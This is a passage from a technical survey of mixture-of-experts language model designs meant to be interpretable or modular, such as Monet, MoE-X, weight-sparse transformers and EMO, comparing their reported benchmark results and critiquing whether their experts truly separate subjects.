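where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the bottom half and Vⱼ and cⱼ to the top half. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, hidden states have 2,048 numbers and each expert has 16 neurons, so one layer's experts need the following:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom matrices | 512 × 16 × 2,048 | 16.8 million |
| Top matrices | 512 × 2,048 × 16 | 16.8 million |
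| Bias terms | 512 × 16 + 512 × 2,048 | 1.1 million |
| Total | | 34.6 million |
| Matrices of 262,144 separate experts | 262,144 × 2 × 16 × 2,048 | 17.2 billion |

The experts in all 24 layers take about 830 million parameters. A second version of Monet splits each expert into left and right halves instead and uses the same number of parameters.

Because Monet's experts share halves, they are less separate than one would expect from their number. The layer has only 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, the same as a layer of the dense OLMo-1B, but Monet can combine them in many more ways. Each expert has one half in common with each of 1,022 others, so an engineer can stop the model from using a particular combination but cannot delete its parameters without damaging those other experts. A Monet expert is not quite a module by the definition used here, because the model does not store it separately.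 The model also reuses each routing decision for four layers in a row, so blocking one numbered expert blocks four different functions.

Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense models of similar size on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives their average per cent accuracy over eight tests.

| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense | Monet, bottom and top halves | Monet, left and right halves |
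|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 50.3 | 51.1 |

The better version of Monet scores a point or less below the dense model, but when the prompts included five worked examples, the gap was 0.7 points at the smallest size and 1.7 at the largest. Monet doesn't save computation, because it computes every neuron for every token and applies the routing weights afterwards.

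Performance therefore mostly survived a fivefold increase in size. Nobody knows whether interpretability did, because Park and colleagues ran their removal experiments only on 1.4-billion-parameter models. For the largest model, they give hand-picked examples, such as an expert that activates on the ends of "Maxwell" and "Einstein". They had the chat version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model describe some of its own experts but did not score the descriptions.

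### Removing subjects, languages and toxic text

To test whether Monet's experts separate knowledge by subject, Park and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. They then blocked each domain's experts in turn. On average, accuracy fell by 2.7 points in the target domain and by 0.2 points elsewhere. Biology and chemistry show the pattern:

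| Experts blocked | Biology accuracy | Chemistry accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 29.6 |
| Biology | 35.8 | 28.8 |
| Chemistry | 38.1 | 24.1 |

This is a double dissociation, which studies of ordinary mixture-of-experts models have not quite produced. No expert in OLMoE met the criterion, so Park and colleagues removed the most active experts for each domain instead. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points in the target domain and 2.2 points elsewhere.

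But the test left little room for large effects. Guessing gives 25 per cent, and blocking the biology experts removed less than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model scored 25.3 per cent in mathematics before any experts were blocked, so its fall of 3.1 points cannot reflect lost knowledge. Engineering has only 145 questions, so its fall of 4.1 points amounts to six questions.

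A model trained on computer code gave much stronger results. Each score is the percentage of programming problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Language | Before | After blocking its experts |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 |
| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 |

Scores on the other languages fell by between 0.6 and 1.8 points on average. In one example, the model without its Python experts completed a Python function with shell commands, and in another it wrote something close to C. Removing the experts may have impaired the model's ability to identify which language to write, as well as its knowledge of Python.

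To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues blocked the experts whose routing scores rose with the toxicity of the text. Without blocking, 93 per cent of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Blocking 4.1 per cent of experts lowered this to 77 per cent without reducing scores on the eight general tests. Blocking 14.4 per cent lowered it to 56 per cent but reduced those scores by about one point.

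All these experiments remove large groups of experts. The biology group has 39,551, counting each expert once per set of four layers that share its routing. Such a group can be selective even if none of its members holds a single concept. A frozen random router would probably also produce some experts that receive mostly biology, and Park and colleagues did not compare Monet with one. About two thirds of the experts belonged to no domain, and the tests don't show what those experts do.

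The published examples of single experts are mixed. One expert responds to "Bay" in place names and another to the same letters in "Bayesian", so the router uses context and not just spelling. But an expert labelled "Biology" also responds to the first letters of "tortoise", "tortured" and "tortilla".

### Fewer active neurons in each expert

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts at eight, with two active, and changed what happens inside them. Their design, MoE-X, treats the whole layer as one very wide network whose neurons are mostly inactive.

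The first change is to use ReLU as the nonlinear function in every expert. In a chess model where each token runs through 4,096 neurons, this cut the average number of non-zero activations per token from about 4,091 to 166.

The second change is a router that prefers experts in which few neurons will be active. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number from the weights. It treats the inputs to an expert's neurons as draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, both of which it can calculate cheaply for each token. The expected number of active neurons is then

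active neurons ≈ D Φ(μ/s)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(μ/s) is the probability that a draw is above zero. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a μ/s of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a μ/s of −2 gives about 47. The router would prefer the second expert.

Chess is a good test because the board position is known after every move. Yang and colleagues trained small models to predict games written as text. For each property of the board, they find the neuron that best predicts it, and their coverage score is the average of these neurons' F1 scores. Their reconstruction score measures how well one can rebuild the board from the neurons' activity.

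| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch Transformer, eight experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, eight experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The two designs with the most experts scored below the dense model, which counts against the idea that more experts make a model easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys are the cause, because raising the score of one row raises the score of every expert in it, so the experts cannot specialise independently. However, a rival team built these models, which were small and predicted chess moves rather than language.

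As in the probing study by Herbst and colleagues, the eight-expert models also had more neurons to choose the best from, with 16,384 in the layer compared with 4,096 in the dense model. In a preliminary experiment by Yang and colleagues, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X's, although the conditions may have differed. Width may therefore matter more than routing. Most of MoE-X's gain over the Switch Transformer came from ReLU, which alone raised reconstruction to 0.829, compared with 0.740 for the new router alone.

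Yang and colleagues compared two sizes of MoE-X language model with GPT-2, an old dense model. On web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for the small GPT-2. The medium MoE-X had 14.8, compared with 17.2 for the medium GPT-2. The MoE-X models used about 50% more parameters per token, so the comparison favors them. The researchers also had a language model describe each of 1,000 random neurons and then judge which of 200 passages activated it. The 100 passages that did activate the neuron came equally from each tenth of its activity range, so the test covered weak activity as well as strong. The small MoE-X did about as well as SAE features from GPT-2, and the medium one did better.

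This is a rare case in which researchers measured interpretability at two model sizes and found that it improved with size, though both models are very small by current standards. The result applies to neurons, not experts, and each MoE-X expert still has thousands of neurons. Choosing experts for their inactivity also gives no reason to expect that each one will receive related text.

### Replacing a layer after training

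PEER, Monet and MoE-X all require training a new model. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) start from a trained dense model and replace one of its feed-forward networks with a layer called a Mixture of Decoders. The new layer learns to reproduce the original network's outputs while the original weights stay frozen.

In the replacement, each expert has its own version of the output matrix D, which multiplies the neurons' activations z. For GPT-2, 21,490 full matrices would take about 51 billion parameters, so each expert n stores only a list cₙ of scaling factors, one for each entry of the output:

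y = (Σ aₙ cₙ) ∗ (Dᵀ z)

Here aₙ is the expert's weight, which is zero for most experts, and ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the shared output Dᵀz is (2, 1) and the only active expert has a weight of 1 and factors (1, 0), the layer's output is (2, 0). If a second expert is also active, with a weight of 1 and factors (0.5, 2), the factors add up to (1.5, 2) and the output is (3, 2). The whole layer has 37.7 million parameters.

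The usual alternative is a transcoder, a wide network that learns to imitate a layer using few active neurons at a time. In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, a Mixture of Decoders imitated the original layers more accurately than transcoders with the same number of active units. This matters because an explanation of a poor copy may not apply to the original. The Mixture of Decoders was no more readable, performing about as well as transcoders on 34 tests of probing and steering. Oldfield and colleagues expect the method to work on models with tens of billions of parameters but lacked the resources to test this.

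The experts in this design are even less independent than Monet's. They all rescale the output of the same dense neurons, which can be as polysemantic as before. A label can describe when an expert runs, but the expert's effect on the text depends on the shared matrix.

### Sparse weights instead of modules

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI pursued the same goal without modules in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They limited the connections between neurons, because a neuron with few connections is less able to mix concepts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

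The models were trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. The circuits it found were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same prediction error.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task needs only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

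Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. From this explanation, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. A label such as "brackets" would not have been enough to predict this mistake.

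Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had not managed to scale them past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some neurons still mixed concepts.

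Encouragingly, widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with experts, which could reduce the compute required.

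### Can experts be too small?

PEER's design relied on a scaling law that Krajewski and colleagues proposed in 2024. It predicts a model's loss L as

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/P^α + b/D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other lower-case and Greek letters are constants. G is the granularity, which is the number of active parameters divided by the size of one expert. As *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes, this law always favours smaller experts.

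In contrast to earlier work, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that with a fixed amount of computation, loss first falls and then rises as experts get smaller. The best granularity was about 12 over a wide range of budgets, and lower when the router balanced its load badly. Papers define granularity differently, but by the definition above, a layer that runs 8,192 neurons per token would do best with experts of about 680 neurons. Monet's experts have 16 neurons and PEER's have one. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted separate scaling laws to models whose experts were split into one, two, four or eight parts, and found that no single set of coefficients described them all. Extrapolating from such models to single-neuron experts is therefore risky.

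PEER's perplexity fell from 23.5 with 16,384 experts to 20.6 with a million, but the total number of parameters grew too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of expert size. A better defense of tiny experts is that a developer who wants a readable model may accept a less efficient one. Monet's loss of about a point is acceptable on those terms if its experts really are easier to read.

### Experts that rarely run

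A layer with very many experts may leave some of them idle. Gao, Meng and colleagues list uneven routing and underused experts as weaknesses of Monet and the Mixture of Decoders. In PEER, all of the million experts ran at least once on the test text, but the load was very uneven. The unevenness score rose from 0.30 with 16,384 experts to 1.06 with a million. Assuming the score uses natural logarithms, a layer that shared its work equally among 35 per cent of its experts and never used the rest would also score 1.06. These figures depend on a normalisation step that spreads the load. Without it, the score was 1.52.

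Idle experts waste memory but don't make a model harder to interpret, since a part that never runs needs no explanation. Experts that run very rarely are a bigger problem because they learn from few tokens, and researchers have few passages on which to test the experts' labels.

### Where mixed concepts can go

Making one part of a model readable may move the mixing of concepts to another. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 about their own design, Softmax Linear Units, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax probability so that strong activations suppress weak ones. For example, inputs of (4, 1, 1) become about (3.6, 0.05, 0.05). More neurons looked interpretable with this design, but the researchers found signs that it had hidden other features in the weak activations. In the chess comparison by Yang and colleagues, Softmax Linear Units scored 0.306 for coverage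 and 0.343 for reconstruction, well below the ordinary dense model.

Even in designs with tiny experts, concepts can mix elsewhere in the model. Monet keeps ordinary attention, and all its experts read from and write to an ordinary residual stream. Many mixture-of-experts models also have a shared expert, which processes every token and can therefore mix any concepts. *Towards Greater Leverage* found that leaving out the shared expert usually makes predictions worse, so developers have a reason to keep it.

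This objection applies least to weight-sparse transformers, because they restrict attention and the token vectors as well as the feed-forward neurons. For the other designs, researchers would have to measure how polysemantic the attention heads and shared experts become as the small experts become less so.

A combination of experts can also encode a concept that none of them encodes alone. *Interpretable by Construction*, a report on a project that extends PEER and Monet, includes an example from a reader. One expert active alone might mean "dog", another alone might mean "cat", and both together might mean "bird". Each expert would appear to have one meaning, and "bird" would appear on neither label. The project's author proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. This would produce false alarms, since experts that each hold one concept,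 such as "December" and "Christmas", would also be active together. A better check is whether a pair has an effect on the output that the two labels don't predict. *Interpretable by Construction* describes models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, in which groups of experts specialize by subject, and acknowledges that it has not yet shown single experts to be monosemantic.

### Too many parts to read

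Even if each expert held exactly one concept, knowing those concepts might not explain what a model does. The 1.4-billion-parameter Monet has 262,144 experts in each of six groups of layers, or about 1.6 million in total. A person reading their labels at one minute each would need about 13 working years and would still not know how the experts combine to produce an answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect the same difficulty with their circuits, which would become extremely large for complex behaviour in capable models. They also think some of what such models do may have no simple description.

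One reply is that AI systems can do the reading. Another is that many uses don't require a complete account of the model. Blocking Monet's Python experts worked without anyone reading their labels, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues propose building readable models of a few important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests. Focusing on a few behaviours makes the task smaller, but it means giving up on understanding the whole model part by part. It also requires knowing in advance which behaviours to study.

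## Modules formed from document boundaries

A developer can try to make experts work in groups, one for each subject, instead of making each expert small enough to hold one concept. A person would then have a few dozen groups to name rather than a million experts. FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX rely on text that people have already sorted by subject, but EMO, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in May 2026, does not. For EMO, Wang and colleagues reasoned that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, so they restricted all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts.

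### One pool for each document

For every token t, the router gives each expert i a probability pₜ(i), as in an ordinary layer. EMO averages these probabilities over the T tokens of the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool D:

D = the d experts with the largest (1/T) Σ pₜ(i)

The layer then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to 1:

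p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), summed over the experts j in D

Each token runs the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. One shared expert also runs on every token, whatever the pool.

In a simplified example, a layer has five experts, and two are active per token. A pool holds three experts. The document is "the surgeon operated".

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Choice without a pool | Choice within the pool |
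|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 2 |
| surgeon | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| operated | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 | | |

The pool consists of experts 1, 2 and 4. Expert 5 is outside the pool, so expert 2 processes "the" in its place, with a weight of 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. If the pool held only two experts, "the" and "surgeon" would have to use the same two. In a legal document, "the" would have to use that document's experts. The constraint discourages any expert from specialising in "the", but each pool then has to handle grammar as well as its subject.

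The average includes tokens from later in the document, which a model does not have when it generates text. In deployment, the model can use either all its experts or a subset that an engineer chose in advance.

The pool size d controls how strict the constraint is. If d equals k, every token in the document uses the same experts, and if d covers all the experts, the layer is an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues first fixed d at 32 and then tried drawing it at random for each document, anywhere from k up to the full number of routed experts. These are the scores on the MMLU test when the model kept only some of its experts:

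| Pool size in training | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

The model with a fixed pool size did worse with all its experts than with 32, so it had adapted to that size. Random pool sizes solved this problem, and the final model uses them. They also loosen the constraint, because with sizes from 8 to 127, the average pool holds about 67 experts and only about one document in five gets a pool of 32 or fewer.

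### Balancing the load over many documents

A load-balancing loss that covers only a few documents pushes each document's tokens towards experts outside its pool. The pressure disappears if the loss covers enough varied documents. For example, if each of four documents uses a different quarter of 128 experts evenly, N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ is 128 × 32 × (1/32)² = 4 for each document. For the four together, it is 128 × 128 × (1/128)² = 1, the value for an even load. Wang and colleagues found that training was unstable when they balanced the load over a few documents and much steadier when they balanced it over many.

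Global balancing helps ordinary models too. Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes and varied how many 4,096-token sequences the loss covered.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences (local / global) | Perplexity, local | Perplexity, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 / 512 | 8.167 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 / 512 | 7.347 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 / 512 | 5.778 | 5.603 |
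| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 / 128 | 5.862 | 5.779 |

The improvement came from the variety of the text rather than from averaging over more tokens, which makes the estimate of each expert's load less noisy. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the load from a random sample of tokens that was as small as a local batch but came from all the sequences. Perplexity in the first setting was then 8.041, almost as good as with global balancing.

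Experts also became more specialised by subject. With local balancing, no expert ran on more than 15 per cent of tokens in code or mathematics. With global balancing, many ran on more than 20 per cent of tokens in mathematics, in models where even routing would run each expert on about 6 per cent or less. Many of the same experts ran often on three collections of Chinese text, and few of them ran often on code. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how often experts ran, so this is evidence of routing specialisation and not of the other two kinds.

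Global balancing made the largest model 5.8 per cent slower to train because the load within each batch was less even. Adding back a weak local loss cut the slowdown to 2.6 per cent. The timing of global balancing mattered more. A model that switched to it from local balancing after a tenth of its training got only about half the benefit, probably because routing stabilizes early.

According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances its load globally and DeepSeek-V3 uses loss-free balancing, both of which leave experts free to specialise. Local balancing may explain why older models such as Mixtral specialised so little by subject, but it is a weaker explanation for recent models.

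### What the constraint costs

Wang and colleagues trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens. They gave an ordinary mixture-of-experts model the same architecture and data. Both have 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token, and 128 experts per layer. With all experts available, they scored as follows:

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
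| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO trails the ordinary model on four of the five measures, although Wang and colleagues describe it as matching. A pair of models trained on 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern, with EMO ahead only on MMLU. The differences in one pair could be chance, but finding them in both makes it more likely that EMO is slightly worse.

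Other attempts to make routing more consistent have had mixed results. *Sticky Routing* adds a penalty for changes in routing between neighbouring tokens, so that a device loads experts into fast memory less often. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) tested the same penalty under rules set in advance and got a negative result. The paper connects this result to measurements of 20 models, which showed a trade-off between consistent routing and an even load.

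### Running a quarter of the experts

The main experiment tests whether a few experts are enough for one subject. Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into 16 subjects, such as physics, law and history. For each subject, they ran the model on example questions, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and kept only the highest-ranked. They then tested the reduced model on other questions in the subject.

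EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average with a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth, while the ordinary model lost about 10 and 15. Guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so a fall of 15 points from 42.4 would leave the ordinary model barely above chance. The models' written answers also differed. When asked how much longer Harry slept than James, EMO with eight experts per layer gave the right answer, while the ordinary model with eight kept repeating "2005".

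As a control, the experiment also tested EMO with randomly chosen experts. Scores fell quickly to the level of guessing as these subsets shrank, so performance depends on which experts remain, not only on how many. Wang and colleagues don't report a closer control that tests each subject with another subject's experts, such as history questions with the physics subset. Some of the advantage over random selection could therefore come from experts that every subject needs.

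Choosing the experts takes very little data. One example question was enough, provided the prompt also contained several worked questions. EMO did about equally well with a more elaborate selection method, Easy-EP. Easy-EP helped the ordinary model keep its scores with larger subsets of experts but did not prevent the collapse with small ones.

Wang and colleagues also compared EMO's subsets with models trained at the smaller size from the start. In the 130-billion-token experiments, a subset of 32 experts matched or outperformed an ordinary model with 32 experts, and a subset of eight matched or outperformed a dense model with equal memory needs. The subsets did worse than the small models on MMLU's "other" category, which contains miscellaneous questions, and Wang and colleagues left that category out of their averages. They regard the failure as further evidence that abilities are localised,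 since no small group of experts should suffice for questions about everything. That is reasonable, but leaving the category out means the averages describe only tasks with a definite subject.

#### Adding the constraint late

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an existing model could acquire the same structure. They took the ordinary model after its 1 trillion tokens of training and applied the pool constraint only during the final 50 billion.

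| Experts kept | EMO, MMLU score | Constraint in final stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| All 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |

Going from 128 experts to 32 lowered this model's score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the ordinary model. Less than 5 per cent of the training therefore produced much of the effect. With all its experts, the late version scored 13.0 on GSM8K, compared with 12.0 for EMO. Its router had presumably settled long before, so a settled router can still change substantially under a strong enough constraint.

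### Topics in one model, word classes in the other

To find out what the groups contain, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's probabilities for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents. An algorithm sorted tokens with similar routing into 32 clusters, and Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote a short description of each cluster.

EMO's clusters had descriptions such as "Health, Medical & Wellness", "News Reporting" and "US Politics & Elections", while the ordinary model's were described as "Prepositions", "Copula Verbs", "Definite Articles" and the like. In Wang and colleagues' example of a health article, nearly every token falls into EMO's health cluster. The ordinary model's most common cluster for the same article is "Possessives & Definite Articles", which the article shares with any other text that contains "the" or "your".

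Part of this contrast follows from the training rule. EMO forces the tokens of a document to share a pool, so their routing is bound to be similar. But two different articles about health need not get similar pools, because a model could satisfy the rule by giving each document an arbitrary pool, just as a hash router gives each word an arbitrary expert.

A second analysis tests this point without the AI-written descriptions. Wang and colleagues averaged the routing of web documents within each of 24 topics from WebOrganizer, an existing collection, and compared the averages. In the ordinary model, most pairs of topics had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical routing. In EMO, similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related topics were closer than unrelated ones, so documents on related topics do tend to share experts. In the early layers of both models,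 routing had little to do with topic.

The ordinary model appears to have used global balancing too, since Wang and colleagues list local balancing among the outdated features of the older OLMoE. If so, global balancing allows experts to divide by topic but is not enough to make them divide mainly by topic.

The groups may also reflect more than topics. A document's source, style, format and language usually stay constant throughout, and the pool constraint rewards a router for following any of them. "News Reporting", for example, is a genre rather than a subject. EMO also has a separate cluster for the first token of every document, and it usually settles into a lasting pattern from the second token onwards. One word is rarely enough to reveal a topic, so some of these early patterns probably depend on something else.

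### An earlier attempt with mutual information

The closest predecessor to EMO is from 2023. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, also wanted modules to emerge without subject labels. They replaced the load-balancing loss with one based on the mutual information between tokens and experts:

L = −H(m) + average of H(m|x)

H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. H(m) is the entropy of expert use over the whole batch, and H(m|x) is the entropy of the router's probabilities for one token x. The loss is lowest when the batch uses all experts equally and the router gives one expert a probability of 1 on each token. With two experts, a router that sends half of the tokens to each with probability 1 has H(m) = 1 bit and H(m|x) = 0, for a loss of −1. A router that gives both experts a probability of 0.5 on every token has a loss of 0.

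This loss does not depend on what words mean, so a hash router that assigned each word to a fixed expert, with equal loads, would minimize it. EMO's constraint rules out that particular solution because the same word has to use different experts in different documents.

Shen and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Expert use differed more between kinds of text than under a conventional load-balancing loss, and similar kinds of text used similar experts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on 15 billion tokens of Python code, with an extra loss that lowered H(m) so that the model relied on fewer experts. They could then delete 40 to 50 per cent of the model's parameters without lowering its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

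The further training could have moved Python into a separate group of experts, so this result doesn't establish that the original training had put it there. In the pruning experiment, Shen and colleagues compared their method with deleting whole layers, not with deleting experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues made that comparison when they tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, and found that it did no better than an ordinary model and got much worse when it kept fewer than 40 per cent of its experts. They give no detailed scores for this attempt, so it is hard to tell how closely their version matched the original.

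### Subsets of ordinary models

Later work suggests that ordinary models can also run with few experts, under easier conditions. *KEEP* (Kleinegger and Alistarh, 2026) tested three models with between 35 billion and 749 billion parameters. The full model reads the prompt, then a simple predictor chooses which experts to keep while the model writes its answer, based on which ones ran on the prompt. The models retained at least 99 per cent of their accuracy with half of their experts, and 90 to 97 per cent with a quarter. EMO retained 97 per cent of its MMLU score with a quarter of its experts.

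The two results are not directly comparable. EMO's subset has to process the question as well as generate the answer, and one subset covers a whole subject instead of a single prompt. The models Kleinegger and Alistarh tested are also much larger. But their results make it doubtful that all ordinary models are as fragile as the one Wang and colleagues trained.

Kleinegger and Alistarh also measured how well a set of experts transfers between subjects. They scored each expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by multiplying its routing weight by the size of its output, and kept the half that scored highest on one kind of prompt. The table shows what percentage of all the experts' contributions came from this half on each kind of prompt.

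| Experts chosen on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93 | 82 | 71 | 53 |
| Code | 88 | 92 | 69 | 56 |
| Science | 82 | 75 | 92 | 57 |
| Creative writing | 54 | 59 | 63 | 98 |

A random half of the experts would account for about 50 per cent. The experts for creative writing are therefore hardly more useful than random ones in mathematics, while mathematics and code share many experts. Each subject had only three prompts, which were used both to choose its experts and to test them on that subject, so the figures on the diagonal are probably too high. Even so, this ordinary model seems to have groups of experts for broad subjects without document pools. EMO makes such groups smaller and more self-sufficient.

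### How much a subset explains

EMO's topics correspond to groups of experts. Wang and colleagues do not analyse what any single expert does, and the pool constraint gives no reason to expect each expert to have one function. This is clearest in a subset of eight experts, where all eight run on every token and so process everything from punctuation to the final answer. The label "biology" might fit the subset as a whole, but it does not describe what any one expert in it does.

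The groups are also large. Wang and colleagues built an ordinary model with 32 experts per layer to match EMO's quarter-size subsets, and it has 4 billion parameters. A "mathematics module" of that size is as hard to understand as any other model that large. An engineer who can run the module alone knows that its experts are enough for mathematics, but not how they work or what else they can do.

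The cluster descriptions do not fill this gap either. They summarise tokens with similar routing, and Wang and colleagues do not report testing whether someone who knows a description can predict the routing of new text. The names of the subsets come from the questions used to choose them, and those questions have a format as well as a subject. In six ordinary models, Zhou and colleagues found that the most important neurons depend on both content and format. Two samples of text with the same content and format shared 61 to 67 per cent of these neurons on average, but multiple-choice questions and free-form text with the same content shared only 35 per cent. A subset chosen with multiple-choice biology questions may therefore reflect the multiple-choice format as well as biology. Wang and colleagues also found that the format of the examples sometimes affected how well a subset performed,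 even when the test format stayed the same.

They propose using the groups to monitor a model. For instance, if it answered a mathematics question mainly with experts for creative writing, a developer could look more closely. This would not require understanding the experts in detail, but it has not yet been tested.

### Removing a subset

Wang and colleagues also suggest disabling groups of experts. A children's application could run without the experts for gambling or adult content, and a developer could restrict the experts for biomedical knowledge. Their experiments don't show that this would work, because they tested only keeping a subject's experts and deleting the rest. Disabling a group removes an ability only if the rest of the model lacks that ability without the group.

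The sizes of the subsets suggest that subjects would be hard to remove individually. If each of 16 subjects has a subset of 32 experts in a layer of 128, each expert belongs to four subsets on average. Deleting the biology subset would probably damage several other subjects, and the remaining 96 experts might still encode a good deal of biology. A smaller subset would overlap less with the others but leave more of the subject in the model.

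One experiment supports the idea that groups of experts are separable. Wang and colleagues took a 32-expert subset out of EMO, trained it further and put it back in place of the original experts. The full model improved, though not as much as the subset had on its own. An engineer can therefore replace a group and keep a working model, which is part of being modular.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) applied a suitable removal test to an ordinary model, Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters. Before removing anything, they identified the 16 experts most strongly associated with each of six kinds of text: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. A group counted as a module only if removing it harmed performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much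 as it harmed performance on any other kind.

Only Arabic passed reliably. Removing its experts raised prediction loss on Arabic by 1.80, compared with at most 0.64 expected from random removal, and the largest rise in another language was 0.43, in English. The result for mathematics depended on the measure. The group passed the looser of two statistical rules but failed the stricter one when judged by the probability that the model gave to correct solutions. Removing it lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and 11 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though these tests used only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. Salomone and colleagues appear to have removed the same expert numbers in every layer, even though expert 30 in one layer has no connection to expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately in each layer, as in EMO, might have found more modules.

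A convincing test of EMO would delete one subject's experts, measure performance on every other subject, and compare the result with a model that had never trained on the deleted subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* makes this comparison for its removable modules.

If developers know what they want to remove, another approach has better evidence. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds new experts to a model and uses selective gradient masking to move hazardous knowledge into them. Cutting out these experts and then lightly applying a standard unlearning method removed about as much of the knowledge as the strongest unlearning methods did, and hardly changed general ability. Unlike EMO, this approach requires someone to decide in advance which knowledge is hazardous and identify text that contains it.

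## Whether modularity survives scaling

EMO has 14 billion parameters, and the largest open models of 2026 have more than a hundred times as many. Findings about EMO apply to those models only if modularity survives scaling. Scaling can mean larger experts, more experts, sparser routing, more training data or longer outputs, and each of these may affect modularity differently.

Modularity survives scaling only if the larger model develops the same kind of module as the smaller one, a description of that module is still as accurate, and removing it is still as selective in which abilities it impairs. A model can meet one requirement and fail another. For instance, it might still have a group of experts for medicine while the label "medicine" covers less of what each expert does.

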